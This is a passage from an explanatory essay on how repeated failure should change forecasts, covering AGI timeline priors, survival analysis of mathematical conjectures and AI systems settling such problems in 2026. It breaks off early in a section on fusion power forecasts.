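A late start date raises the probability of AGI most when the first-trial probability is high. With an earlier start, such a prior makes AGI before 2020 fairly likely, so the fact that it didn't happen lowers the probability for later years considerably.

His overall estimate, which averages several of these priors and keeps some weight on AGI being impossible, is 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. His low estimate for 2036 is 1% and his high estimate is 18%. He considers both quite extreme because the low one combines several cautious choices, such as using a first-trial probability of 1/1,000 and leaving out computing, and the high one combines several bold choices.

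### Objections to the framework

Critics have objected most to the idea of a trial. AI research builds on earlier work, so nobody could have produced AGI in 1957, yet the formula gives the first year the highest chance of success. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains the framework with diagrams. A commenter on its LessWrong version called the prior "useless" and argued that there is no clear-cut first trial, let alone one with a sensible probability that bears on all later trials.

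Davidson accepts that the trials are unrealistic. He replies that a forecaster could start counting later, or use a model in which AGI requires several steps, which gives similar answers after a few decades. His main defence is that the forecaster can ignore the trials and treat the formula as her probability distribution over how much time or effort AGI will take. He then checks how much the shape of that distribution matters. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4.2% under his rule and 5.2% if the yearly chance never falls. With 1/100, the figures are 8.9% and 15%, so the choice of rule matters more when the first-trial probability is higher.

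This answers most of the commenter's complaint. With one virtual success, the forecaster can set N without imagining a first trial, by asking how many years of research she would have thought gave a 50% chance of producing AGI. She still needs a good reason for her answer, and the reference classes provide only a weak one.

The framework also can't represent confidence that AGI will arrive by a certain point. Suppose someone is sure that AGI needs more than 10^20 computing operations and 90% sure that it needs no more than 10^40. If each tenfold increase is a trial, the rule with one virtual success must put more than half of the probability below 10^23, because its long tail would otherwise leave more than 10% above 10^40. For such beliefs, Davidson recommends spreading the probability evenly over the factors of ten.

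One of the three academics who reviewed the report before publication called it the most serious attempt at the question they had seen, but wouldn't bet money on its conclusions. The reviewer objected to reducing everything to a single probability, which treats a coin known to be fair the same as a coin of unknown bias. They also objected that the report didn't state how confident to be in its range, and that its model left out events that could change the odds, such as a government hostile to AI research or an attack on a country that seemed close to AGI. They preferred to keep several weighted priors separate and choose the action that risks the least regret.

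Davidson granted in his reply that the report probably misses some considerations, and said that he wanted to start with the simplest analysis. He also gave an example in which the reviewer's approach changes the decision. Suppose that investing in AI safety is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far, while not investing is worth 1 either way. Only one of five equally weighted priors implies that AGI is near. Investing then has an expected value of 0.6, so someone who maximises expected value doesn't invest. But the largest possible regret is 1 from investing and 2 from not investing, so someone who minimises the largest possible regret invests.

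When a forum critic later described all three reviews as strongly negative, he replied that two of them had questioned the precision of the numbers and the use of a single probability. He said neither had focused on whether the estimate was too high or too low.

A different objection, in the comments on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, would imply that AGI is closer. If the number of people interested in when AI will arrive grows exponentially, half of all such people live within about one doubling of its arrival, so a randomly chosen one should expect it soon. This is Gott's argument with people in place of years, and Caves's criticism applies here too, because someone who knows how large the field has become still needs a prior over how much larger it will grow.

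The method's most serious limitation, which Davidson points out himself, is that it ignores how close AI systems are to AGI and how fast they are improving. He notes that some people consider this the most important evidence. In 2021 he thought that leaving it out made his near-term probabilities too high, because the best systems were still far from AGI. For readers sure that AGI wouldn't arrive by 2025, he recalculated the forecast on that assumption, and his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 fell from 8.0% to 4.6%. If the yearly chance were constant, losing five of the 16 years would have lowered it only to about 5.6%.

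Evidence from outside the method can also raise the forecast. Davidson noted that surveys of experts and a colleague's draft report on the computing needed for transformative AI gave higher probabilities than his. He advised readers to move towards those figures as far as they trusted them. The 2.6% for the ten years to 2036 is a starting point for someone who has seen nothing of AI since 1956, and she should revise it once she sees what current systems can do.

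## How failure shifts belief between easy, hard and impossible

Most of the rules so far assume that the event will eventually happen. A forecaster who doubts this has to decide how far each year of failure should move her towards "harder than I thought" and how far towards "never". Three hypotheses are enough to illustrate this.

### Three hypotheses

Suppose an event is easy, with a 5% chance of happening each year, hard, with a 0.5% chance, or impossible. The forecaster starts with 40% on easy, 40% on hard and 20% on impossible. Thirty years then pass without the event. The chance of that was 0.95³⁰, or 21%, if the event is easy, 0.995³⁰, or 86%, if it is hard, and 100% if it is impossible. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the matching chance, which gives 0.086, 0.344 and 0.200. Dividing each by their total, 0.630, gives new probabilities of about 14% for easy, 55% for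 hard and 32% for impossible.

| Years without the event | Easy | Hard | Impossible | Chance in the next year | Chance in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 20% | 2.2% | 18% |
| 30 | 14% | 55% | 32% | 1.0% | 8.1% |
| 70 | 2% | 57% | 41% | 0.4% | 3.7% |
| 150 | under 0.1% | 49% | 51% | 0.24% | 2.4% |
| 300 | 0% | 31% | 69% | 0.15% | 1.5% |

The more likely a hypothesis made success in a given year, the more a failure that year counts against it. The odds of easy against hard therefore halve every 15 years, while the odds of hard against impossible take 138 years to halve. For the first few decades, failure mostly reduces belief in "easy", and much of that belief shifts to "hard". Belief in "hard" peaks at 58% after about 57 years, then falls, and "impossible" overtakes it after 139 years.

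The chance for the next year is the average of the three yearly chances, weighted by the current probability of each hypothesis. At the start, the easy hypothesis accounts for 2.0 of the 2.2 percentage points. After 70 years it accounts for 0.1 of the 0.4, so losing more confidence in it has little effect and the forecast changes slowly from then on. This is Ord's averaging over unknown rates, with three rates instead of a continuous range.

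Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion*, applied the same reasoning to 56 years of AI research. They imagined tossing a coin of unknown weighting every year. If the coin had a 10% chance of landing on "AI" each year, the chance of 56 failures in a row would be only 0.3%. But they noted that these failures hardly change the relative probabilities of a coin that takes 200 years on average to land on "AI" and one that takes 2 million. The 200-year coin, which is the hard hypothesis above, has a 76% chance of failing 56 times in a row, compared with almost 100% for the slower coin.

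The forecaster has to keep updating her probabilities for the three hypotheses. As with nuclear war, she can't just compound her first estimate. A 2.2% chance each year comes to 89% over a century, but she gives only an 80% chance that the event is possible at all. Davidson makes the same point with a button that either pops on half of all presses or never pops, where its owner thinks the two are equally likely. An owner who never updates gives each press a 25% chance of a pop, which comes to 58% over three presses. But the owner also gives a 50% chance that the button never pops, so the chance of a pop can't be more than 50%. Davidson says he thought this updating was optional until he worked through the example.

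### Davidson's updated weights

When Davidson applies this to AGI, each of his hypotheses is a rule with its own first-trial probability. He gives the rules equal weight in 1956, then updates those weights using the failures up to the end of 2020.

| First-trial probabilities, equally weighted at the start | Weights by 2020 | AGI by 2036, weights never updated | AGI by 2036, weights updated |
|---|---|---|---|
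| 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000 | 7%, 36% and 56% | 9.5% | 5.4% |
| 1/10 and 1/100 | 17% and 83% | 13% | 10% |
| 1/100 and 1/1,000 | 39% and 61% | 5.2% | 4.4% |
| 1/1,000 and 1/10,000 | 49% and 51% | 0.82% | 0.80% |

The three-hypothesis example shows the same pattern. Sixty-four years of failure are enough to discredit the most optimistic rule but barely help distinguish 1/1,000 from 1/10,000.

The 1/10 rule keeps 7% of the weight because it lowers the yearly chance after each failure, from 10% at the start to 1 in 74 for 2021. Under this rule, a run of 64 failures had a 12% chance. If the yearly chance had stayed at 10%, the same run would have had about a 0.1% chance, and the rule would have lost almost all its weight.

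The start date also matters, because a rule loses weight only for the failures it counts. Davidson pairs several rules with his central calendar-year rule, giving both rules in each pair a starting weight of 50%. An aggressive rule that counts growth in computing from 1956 falls to 23%. The rule based on the computing done by evolution, which starts counting very late, rises to 55%.

### Letting AGI be impossible

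Davidson then puts 20% on AGI being impossible and 80% on a single rule, and again updates on the failures up to the end of 2020.

| First-trial probability | Weight on "impossible" by 2020 | AGI by 2036, if "impossible" starts at 0% | AGI by 2036, if it starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 21% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| 1/300 | 23% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| 1/100 | 29% | 8.9% | 6.3% |
| 1/50 | 37% | 12% | 7.9% |
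| 1/20 | 52% | 16% | 7.7% |
| 1/10 | 67% | 18% | 5.9% |

The forecast in the last column rises and then falls as the first-trial probability increases, because 64 failures are stronger evidence that AGI is impossible for someone who expected quick success. The effect is largest under Laplace's rule, which has a first-trial probability of 1/2. It would raise the probability of "impossible" to 94% and leave about a 1.1% chance of AGI by 2036, almost the same as with a first-trial probability of 1/1,000.

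Davidson finds it implausible that 64 years of failure should make anyone two thirds sure that AGI is impossible. He concludes that the high first-trial probabilities must be wrong, and treats the table as a strong reason to keep the first-trial probability below 1/20 and a weak reason to keep it below 1/100. This is a fair way to test a prior, because a forecaster who wouldn't change her beliefs after the failures in the way her prior implies probably never held that prior.

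This inference is weaker than it looks, because the table offers only one alternative to each rule, so any belief the rule loses has to go to "impossible". Suppose a forecaster instead starts with 40% on the 1/10 rule, 40% on the 1/1,000 rule and 20% on "impossible". If AGI is possible, her chance for the first year is about 1/20, the value for which the table gives 52% on "impossible" after 64 failures. She ends up with only 32% on "impossible", because most of what the 1/10 rule lost went to the 1/1,000 rule. The table's large shift toward "impossible" therefore applies to people who were both hopeful and confident in 1956, but not to people who were hopeful and thought AGI might well be very hard.

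### A search that can run out

In these examples, failure lowers both the chance that the event will ever happen and the chance that it happens next. A search through a limited number of places is different. In the desk problem from Falk and colleagues, an assistant puts letters in the desk 80% of the time, and a letter in the desk is equally likely to be in any of its eight drawers. The searcher opens the drawers one by one.

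The 20% chance that the letter is not in the desk is equivalent to two locked drawers, each as likely to hold the letter as any of the eight she can open. After she finds i drawers empty, 10 − i equally likely places remain, and she can open 8 − i of them. The chance that the letter is in the desk is therefore (8 − i)/(10 − i), and the chance that it is in the next drawer is 1/(10 − i).

Falk and colleagues contrast this with a forgetful searcher, who may open the same drawer again. Their other example is a drunk man at his front door who keeps retrying keys that have failed.

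| Empty drawers so far | In the desk | In the next drawer | In the desk, forgetful search | In the next drawer opened, forgetful search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% | 78% | 9.7% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% | 70% | 8.8% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% | 61% | 7.6% |

After each failure, the careful searcher should think success on the next try more likely but eventual success less likely, as with the late bus. The forgetful searcher should think both less likely, as in the three-hypothesis example, where a failed year leaves just as many things to try. Which searcher a research problem resembles depends on whether failed attempts eliminate possibilities from a limited list.

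One of Davidson's forecasts for AGI works like the desk. He divides the range from 10²¹ to 10⁴¹ computing operations into 20 factors of ten, gives each a 4% chance of being where AGI arrives, and leaves a 20% chance that AGI needs more than 10⁴¹. By 2020 the largest training runs had covered about 2.7 of the 20 without producing AGI. This raises the chance for each remaining factor of ten to about 4.5%, while the chance that AGI arrives anywhere in the range falls from 80% to 78%. If training runs had covered 15 of the 20 without producing AGI, the two chances would be 10% and 50%.

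The rise depends entirely on having an end-point, the last drawer. Davidson bases his end-point on the idea that as much computing as evolution used would probably be enough. If the end-point were arbitrary, the chance at each step would be arbitrary too.

### How people judge an empty drawer

The 61 students in the first test by Falk and colleagues got the numbers wrong, but many got the direction of change right. Each student answered one question about the overall chance of success and one about the chance at the next step. One question was about the desk and the other about the late bus. Thirty-five students gave answers in which the overall chance fell as failures added up, and 27 gave answers in which the chance at the next step rose.

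In 43 of the 122 answers, students kept the overall chance fixed. In the desk example, this gives an 80% chance that the letter is in the eighth drawer after the first seven are found empty, when the correct figure is 33%. In another 38 answers, students kept the chance for each drawer or time slot fixed. In the desk example, this lowers the overall chance too fast, to 70% after one empty drawer, 40% after four and 10% after seven.

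Both mistakes can also occur in technology forecasts. A forecaster who stays 80% sure of success by a deadline, however little time remains, holds the overall chance constant. One who crosses out the years that have passed but never rescales the chances for the remaining years holds each year's chance constant.

Falk and colleagues suggest that students saw the 80% as a property of the desk, like its colour, when it described what the searcher knew. Statistics lessons may have made this worse. Students learn that past coin tosses don't affect the next one, and some applied that lesson to the drawers. One compared the search to a lottery, in which the chance of winning stays the same however often you play.

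A few students ignored the stated odds. Seventeen answers treated success as certain at the start, and ten treated it as fifty-fifty. One student who assumed the bus was coming gave it an 83% chance after five minutes with no bus, although the problem stated a starting chance of 60%.

Drawing the missing possibilities as two locked drawers helped again in a larger survey. Of 109 students in Jerusalem, 44% then calculated the overall chances correctly and 67% correctly calculated the chances for the next drawer, but none of them solved the bus problem that followed. Falk and colleagues think the bus problem is harder to redraw because the missing 40% stands for routes that have stopped running, which can't be represented by adding more minutes after midnight. Forecasters have the same difficulty with "never", which can't be represented by adding later dates to a calendar.

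Teigen and Keren (2007), in *Waiting for the bus*, found similar errors with a simpler problem. A bus leaves early on 10% of days and runs more than ten minutes late on another 10%. Fred arrives on time and waits ten minutes without seeing it. Either the bus left early or it is running more than ten minutes late, and the two are equally likely, so he has a 50% chance of catching it. Most people answered 10% or 90%. All these problems supply the starting odds. Someone forecasting AGI also has to guess those odds, so she is unlikely to do better by intuition.

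### What "impossible" should mean for AGI

Landgrebe and Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023) that AGI is impossible, because engineers could match human intelligence only by emulating the brain in software, and mathematics can't predict the behaviour of anything as complex as a brain. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that they show at most that present mathematical techniques can't do it. To prove AGI impossible, they would have to rule out every technique anyone might yet invent. He also doubts that AGI needs an exact emulation, since people manage without perfect predictions.

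The two readings of "impossible" lead to different forecasts. If AGI is impossible in principle, its yearly chance is permanently zero. If it is impossible only with present methods, the chance is zero until someone finds a better method, and could then be high. Seventy years of failure fit both readings equally well, so that record can't help a forecaster choose between them.

"Never" is broader still, because under Davidson's definition AGI would also never arrive if such systems always cost more than human workers, or if people gave up trying. His weight on "impossible" also covers some cases in which AGI is possible but very hard. He raised it to allow for the view that AGI needs so many separate advances that a century of work has almost no chance of achieving them all. This does little harm to a forecast that ends in 2100, but it means that his 10% isn't an estimate of the chance that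 AGI can't exist.

The starting weight on "impossible" has to come from arguments about the thing being forecast. In the supplement *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, Davidson points to the human brain, which proves that general intelligence can exist, and to the many experts who think AGI is feasible. Davidson concedes that intelligence outside biology might still be impossible, and would consider a much higher starting weight for turning lead into gold.

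### Whether non-arrival can confirm it

Each year without the event raises the probability that it is impossible. In the three-hypothesis example, that probability reaches 95% after 726 years and 98.7% after 1,000. It rises this high only because the forecaster considered no yearly chance between 0.5% and zero. However long the wait has been, some yearly chance is low enough to explain it almost as well as impossibility does. Suppose she splits the 40% on "hard" equally between a yearly chance of 0.5% and one of 0.005%, or about once in 20,000 years. After 1,000 years, she should put only 51% on "impossible" and 49% on the 0.005% chance.

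Davidson's rules include such low rates from the start, so they approach certainty even more slowly. With his central first-trial probability of 1/300 and an initial 20% on "impossible", the probability that AGI is impossible would reach 50% after 897 years of failure and 95% after more than 22,000 years.

The fact that people are still trying is also weak evidence either way. Davidson's supplement treats continued research as a mildly good sign, because researchers would probably abandon a hopeless project. But Benkert and Letina (2024), in *Never-ending Search for Innovation*, model a researcher who chooses among several projects, at most one of which can succeed. If the search is worth starting, her best policy is to continue until she finds the innovation, even though she may never find it.

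The difference between hard and impossible matters little for a near-term forecast. After 70 years in the three-hypothesis example, moving ten percentage points of probability from "impossible" to "hard" raises the chance that the event ever happens from 59% to 69%, but raises the chance that it happens in the next ten years only from 3.7% to 4.2%.

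## Testing the rules on open problems in mathematics

Mathematics is one of the few fields where forecasters can check these rules against many completed waits, because a conjecture (a statement proposed but not yet proved or disproved) usually has a known date of proposal and, eventually, of proof. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) lists such dates. The wait lasted from 1949 to 1973 for the Weil conjectures, from 1959 to 2013 for the Kadison–Singer problem, and only from 1973 to 1975 for the art gallery problem. Whether a conjecture has been proved is also much less open to dispute than whether AGI has arrived.

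If the hazard is constant, an old problem is as likely to be solved next year as a young one. Under Laplace's rule, with each year counted as a trial, the old problem is much less likely to be solved. The table compares Laplace's rule with a constant hazard under which half of the remaining conjectures are settled every 117 years, as estimated by the research group AI Impacts.

| Age of the problem | Solved next year, constant hazard | Solved next year, Laplace's rule | Solved within ten years, constant hazard | Solved within ten years, Laplace's rule |
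|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.6% | 8.3% | 5.8% | 48% |
| 50 years | 0.6% | 1.9% | 5.8% | 16% |
| 150 years | 0.6% | 0.7% | 5.8% | 6.2% |
| 300 years | 0.6% | 0.3% | 5.8% | 3.2% |

The two rules agree for problems about 167 years old. To choose between them, a forecaster needs to know whether young problems are solved at a higher rate than old ones.

### Counting the problems that are still open

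The best-known forecast from data of this kind is about P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. In New Scientist in December 2010, Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland used the time mathematicians had taken to solve 18 problems to estimate a 50% chance that someone would settle P versus NP by 2024.

*On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2012) describes the argument that followed. One reader objected that the method used only solved problems. A later reply in the magazine was that past waits are a poor guide, because there are now many more mathematicians, with better tools.

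The reader's objection is serious. A conjecture from 1990 could be among the problems solved by 2010 only if it had taken 20 years or less. Any from that year that will take a century were still open, so the method left them out. Hisano and Sornette found that the number of new conjectures grows by about 2% a year, and their equations show how large the error can be. If each conjecture has a 1% chance of being solved every year, the average wait is 100 years. But recent conjectures are the most numerous, and the recent ones solved so far were all solved quickly, so the average wait among solved problems is 33 years.

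The usual remedy is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. It counts an open conjecture at every age the conjecture has reached, then drops it without assuming a date for its solution. Suppose mathematicians solved three conjectures after 10, 30 and 60 years, and three others are still open at ages 20, 50 and 100.

| Age | Conjectures still under observation and unsolved at this age | Solved at this age | Estimated share that last longer |
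|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 6 | 1 | 5/6 = 83% |
| 30 years | 4 | 1 | 83% × 3/4 = 63% |
| 60 years | 2 | 1 | 63% × 1/2 = 31% |

An estimated 31% of conjectures stay unsolved for more than 60 years when the open problems are included, compared with none when only the three solved problems are counted. The method assumes that a problem that is 20 years old today has the same chance of being solved as earlier problems had at that age.

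In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal reports that AI Impacts applied this estimator to conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, using dates it collected in 2014 and updated in 2020. The share of conjectures still open falls exponentially with a half-life of 117 years, which means a constant hazard of about 0.6% a year. This matches the rate of about 1/170 that Davidson took from mathematical conjectures when setting a first-trial probability for AGI.

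Hisano and Sornette also used Wikipedia's list of conjectures. They found dates for 144 of them, of which mathematicians had settled 60 by January 2012. They then simulated lists of conjectures, with more new ones every year, to find the distribution of waits that best reproduced the real list. A constant hazard of 1% a year did well. Both studies give a figure of about 100 years, but Hisano and Sornette's is the average wait and Bergal's is the half-life. The average wait at Bergal's hazard is 169 years.

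Neither study shows that the hazard is constant. Hisano and Sornette tried three other shapes, found no significant difference in fit, and preferred the constant hazard because it was the simplest. One of the alternatives, a Burr distribution, has a power-law tail with an exponent of one half, the same as the rule with half a virtual success. The constant hazard gives an unsolved problem of any age a 9.5% chance of being solved within ten years. The Burr distribution gives a similar chance, 6.8%, for a 50-year-old problem, but only 1.5% for a 300-year-old one. The 144 conjectures are too few to decide between a constant hazard and a falling one.

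### The forecast for P versus NP

Hisano and Sornette put the chance of a solution to P versus NP by 2024 at 41%, and concluded that the earlier 50% was optimistic but of the right order. They write that the figure allows for growth in the number of mathematicians, but they don't show the calculation. A 1% hazard also gives 41% for the 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem, to 2024. If that is how they got it, they mistakenly counted the 41 years that had already passed without a solution. From the start of 2012, a 1% hazard gives an 11% chance by 2024, Bergal's hazard gives 7%, and Laplace's rule gives 22%.

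P versus NP is still open in December 2026, which is weak evidence against the high forecasts. A reader who had trusted the 50% and the 11% forecasts equally should now put 36% on the first and 64% on the second. One problem isn't enough to show which rule is better.

### Why a falling hazard can look constant

All these estimates rely on conjectures that people remember. A problem solved within two years seldom gets a name or a Wikipedia article. Hisano and Sornette think their list is missing many conjectures that took from a few years to a few decades to solve, and they fitted their models only to waits of at least 20 years. In Bergal's curve, which starts from the year each conjecture was posed, the missing quick solutions make the hazard for young problems look too low.

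Bergal suspects the opposite error for old problems, that their hazard looks too high. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone eventually solved it, so many old conjectures that remain unsolved would be missing from the data. Both errors flatten the curve, so both favour a constant hazard over Laplace's rule. The curve also has few data points in its last hundred years, so it is least reliable for the oldest problems, for which Laplace's rule gives a lower yearly chance of a solution than a constant hazard does.

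Growth in the number of mathematicians can also flatten the curve. Suppose each year of one mathematician's work has the same unknown chance of solving a problem, and the number working on it grows by 2% a year. After a long wait, the total work done so far also grows by about 2% a year. Laplace's rule, applied to work instead of calendar time, gives a yearly chance that settles at about 2%. With half a virtual success, it settles at about 1%, which is Hisano and Sornette's estimate. The chance per calendar year can therefore stay constant while the chance per year of work falls.

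It is unclear whether the work on each problem grew like this. Hisano and Sornette found that the number of new conjectures had grown about as fast as the world's population, which they used as a stand-in for the number of mathematicians. If so, there may be no more mathematicians per conjecture now than a century ago.

### A test that began in 2022

Fixing the list of problems first and then waiting to see which are solved removes some of these biases. *Math conjectures and their probabilities of survival* (Sempere, 2022) lists 206 conjectures from Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems on 1 November 2022. The absence of problems that were solved quickly doesn't matter here, because the count starts with problems that are already open and have known ages.

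Sempere approximated some dates and left out problems without a substantial article, along with many conjectures about primes. He used Laplace's rule to set each remaining problem's yearly chance of being solved from its age, then simulated how many would be solved. The last two columns of the table show the expected number of solutions from the same list under the constant hazards.

| Years from November 2022 | Laplace's rule, 90% interval | Laplace's rule, 98% interval | Expected at 1% a year | Expected at 0.6% a year |
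|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 to 16 | 4 to 18 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 11 to 24 | 9 to 27 | 10 | 6 |
| 10 | 23 to 40 | 20 to 43 | 20 | 12 |

Three years is too short to separate the rules cleanly. At 0.6% a year, the 90% interval for three years is 1 to 7, which overlaps with the interval for Laplace's rule. The simulated intervals are also too narrow, because they treat the conjectures as independent when one new technique can settle several at once.

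Sempere planned to count the solved problems after three, five and ten years. If a count fell outside the 99% interval, he would be more sceptical about using Laplace's rule in arbitrary domains. He would then try adding "pseudo-counts", which work like virtual successes. He would choose the number of pseudo-counts that fits the three-year result and check whether it also predicts the later results.

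The three-year count was due in November 2025, but neither Sempere nor anyone else appears to have published one. Doing the count would be worthwhile because it would cover the last period before AI systems began to settle famous conjectures. Proofs from 2026 will count only toward the five-year result, due in November 2027.

### The proofs of 2026

Four of the oldest problems solved in 2026 had been open for between 80 and 167 years. The last column of the table gives the chance that Laplace's rule would have given each of them, in November 2022, of being solved within five years. A constant hazard of 0.6% a year gives each a 2.9% chance.

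| Problem | Posed | Outcome in 2026 | Five-year chance from November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | Proved | 3.0% |
| Erdős Problem 1 | 1931 | Disproved | 5.2% |
| Jacobian conjecture | 1939 | Disproved | 5.6% |
| Unit distance conjecture | 1946 | Disproved | 6.1% |

In May, a counterexample from OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* calls it the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model. A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when someone can work back from a formula's outputs to its inputs, followed in July. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, reports that mathematicians had verified it by the next morning.

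The Riemann hypothesis, which is about the distribution of prime numbers, dates to 1859 (Maier, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it the next day. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) also reports a full set of machine checks that found no errors.

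These four proofs don't refute Laplace's rule by themselves. The problems are in the table because someone settled them, and choosing problems that way repeats Arbesman and Courtland's mistake. A fair test starts with a list of open problems and counts how many are later settled. AI researchers have now tried the problems on several such lists.

Two of them come from a website where the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects problems that Paul Erdős posed. In May 2026 a Google DeepMind team announced that its system had settled 9 of 353 open problems, for a few hundred dollars each. The real number may be lower, because Adamczewski and Bloom note in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the nine formal statements came from seven problems, and that the system had unambiguously resolved only four of those.

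For their own test, Bloom picked the hardest and most interesting problems still open in August 2026 and wrote them as 68 conjectures in Lean. Five AI models each got one attempt at every conjecture, with a budget of $300. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two, and the other four settled none. With repeated attempts and larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra settled five, including Erdős Problem 1, which Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem. One successful attempt at that problem took 27 hours and cost $405.

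A third, much less distinguished list comes from *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026), which gave language models 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. Most had probably received little earlier attention. With a budget of $50 per attempt, the models settled 147. Some of these results don't count because the Lean version of the conjecture didn't match the original. One "disproof" used the number zero to refute a statement about positive numbers. Adamczewski advises scepticism about any conjecture that cost less than $5 to settle (*Language models resolving OEIS conjectures*, 2026).

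The largest list is OpenAI's. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published results on 372 of them in October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372, about 234, as fully solved. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the 372, and OpenAI withdrew three proofs within days.

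The next table shows, for each result, how many years it would take to settle the same share of problems at a constant hazard of 0.6%.

| List | Problems | Settled | Equivalent years at 0.6% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's Erdős problems | 353 | 9 | 4 |
| Adamczewski and Bloom's Erdős conjectures | 68 | 5 | 13 |
| OpenAI's problems | about 4,000 | about 234 | 10 |
| Adamczewski's integer-sequence conjectures | 492 | 147 | 60 |

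The comparison is rough, because the 0.6% comes from famous conjectures and most of these problems are less well known. But every project ran for far fewer years than the last column gives. Laplace's rule would not have done much better than the constant hazard. It gives a 50-year-old problem a 1.9% chance of being solved within a year, so it would have predicted about one success a year from 68 such problems. GPT-6 Astra produced five successes within four months of the date when Adamczewski and Bloom's problems were all still open.

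### When a year no longer measures failed attempts

If each year is a trial, Laplace's rule counts 1926 and 2026 as equivalent attempts on a problem. That was never accurate for obscure problems. Bloom says that many of the Erdős problems AI solved had been forgotten by mathematicians until his website made them popular. They had gone unsolved for decades, but few of those years included a serious attempt.

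Suppose a mathematician posed a conjecture in 1976, colleagues spent a total of one year on it, and everyone then forgot about it. Laplace's rule, applied to the conjecture's age in calendar years, gives a 1.9% chance that it will be resolved in 2026. But suppose an AI system does the equivalent of another year of work on it that year. If we count years of work instead, the version of the rule that doesn't depend on the time unit gives a 50% chance. The 50 years since 1976 are much weaker evidence of difficulty than they appear, because they included only one year of work.

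The amount of work per year rose sharply in 2026. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) examined 32,944 mathematics preprints from March to 20 August. The share whose authors disclosed substantive help from AI, such as constructing a proof, grew from 1.4% in March to 14% in August. These papers named open problems 717 times, and their authors described 510 of the cases as fully resolved.

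An AI model extracted these labels from the papers, and some are wrong. For example, the oldest entry among the resolved problems is the Ramanujan–Nagell theorem, which Trygve Nagell had already proved in 1948. Even so, the rise in disclosed AI use over six months is far too fast for a forecast that assumes steady growth of about 2% a year.

Individual attempts also take little effort now. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that most of the October results came from a single prompt, whereas Alpöge guided Claude for months.

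Counting the work done on a problem explains why so many neglected problems were solved, but it explains the solution of famous ones less well. Mathematicians had worked on the Riemann hypothesis for generations. For Laplace's rule to give even odds of a proof in 2026, AI would have to do as much work that year as they had done in all the years before. It may have come close if an hour of AI work achieves as much as many hours of a mathematician's. Or AI may have used methods that people were unlikely to try, in which case the long record of human failure was weak evidence about its chances. We can't tell from the proof alone which explanation is right.

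Repeated attempts give some evidence about whether success depends mainly on luck or on the problem. Unlike a mathematician, an AI system can start the same search from scratch each time. GPT-6 Astra disproved one of Adamczewski and Bloom's conjectures in all six attempts and proved another in all four. It settled three more in some attempts but not others, and failed in all 172 attempts at 56 others.

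Across the 61 conjectures it tried more than once, it therefore succeeded in 14 of 192 attempts, or 7%. If every conjecture had the same 7% chance on each attempt, the probability of six successes in six attempts at a given conjecture would be less than one in a million. The conjectures must differ greatly in how hard they are for this system, so two or three failures should considerably lower the forecast for its next attempt at the same conjecture, even though budgets and set-ups varied between attempts.

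Failures by one model are a much poorer guide to how the next model will do. Applying Laplace's rule to the 272 pooled failures of the other four models would have given GPT-6 Astra only a 20% chance of settling at least one of the 68 conjectures on its first try at each, but it settled two.

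## Fusion power and self-driving cars after repeated missed dates

Engineers who need money for a power plant or a new kind of car usually have to say when it will be ready. Fusion and self-driving cars both have long records of missed dates. A missed date can mean that the technology is harder than people thought, that nobody paid for the work, or that the forecaster was overconfident. Each of these should change the next forecast in a different way.

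A fusion plant would generate electricity by joining light atomic nuclei, the process that powers the Sun. Physicists began secret research on fusion power in the early 1950s. By February 1968 the physicist David Rose expected full-scale development to start within five years and fusion to reach the grid 20 to 30 years after that, between about 1988 and 2003 (Science News' *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn’t delivered clean energy* reprints the forecast). No fusion plant has supplied a grid yet.

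### A plan with five dates

The *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976), from the US government's energy research agency, ERDA, sets out five funding paths, each with its own forecast date for a demonstration plant.

| Funding path | Demonstration plant running | Total cost from 1978, in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Level research budget | Perhaps never | No total given |
| Moderate growth | About 2005 | $16.2 billion |
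| Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| Accelerated | About 1993 | $14.8 billion |
| Maximum effort | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

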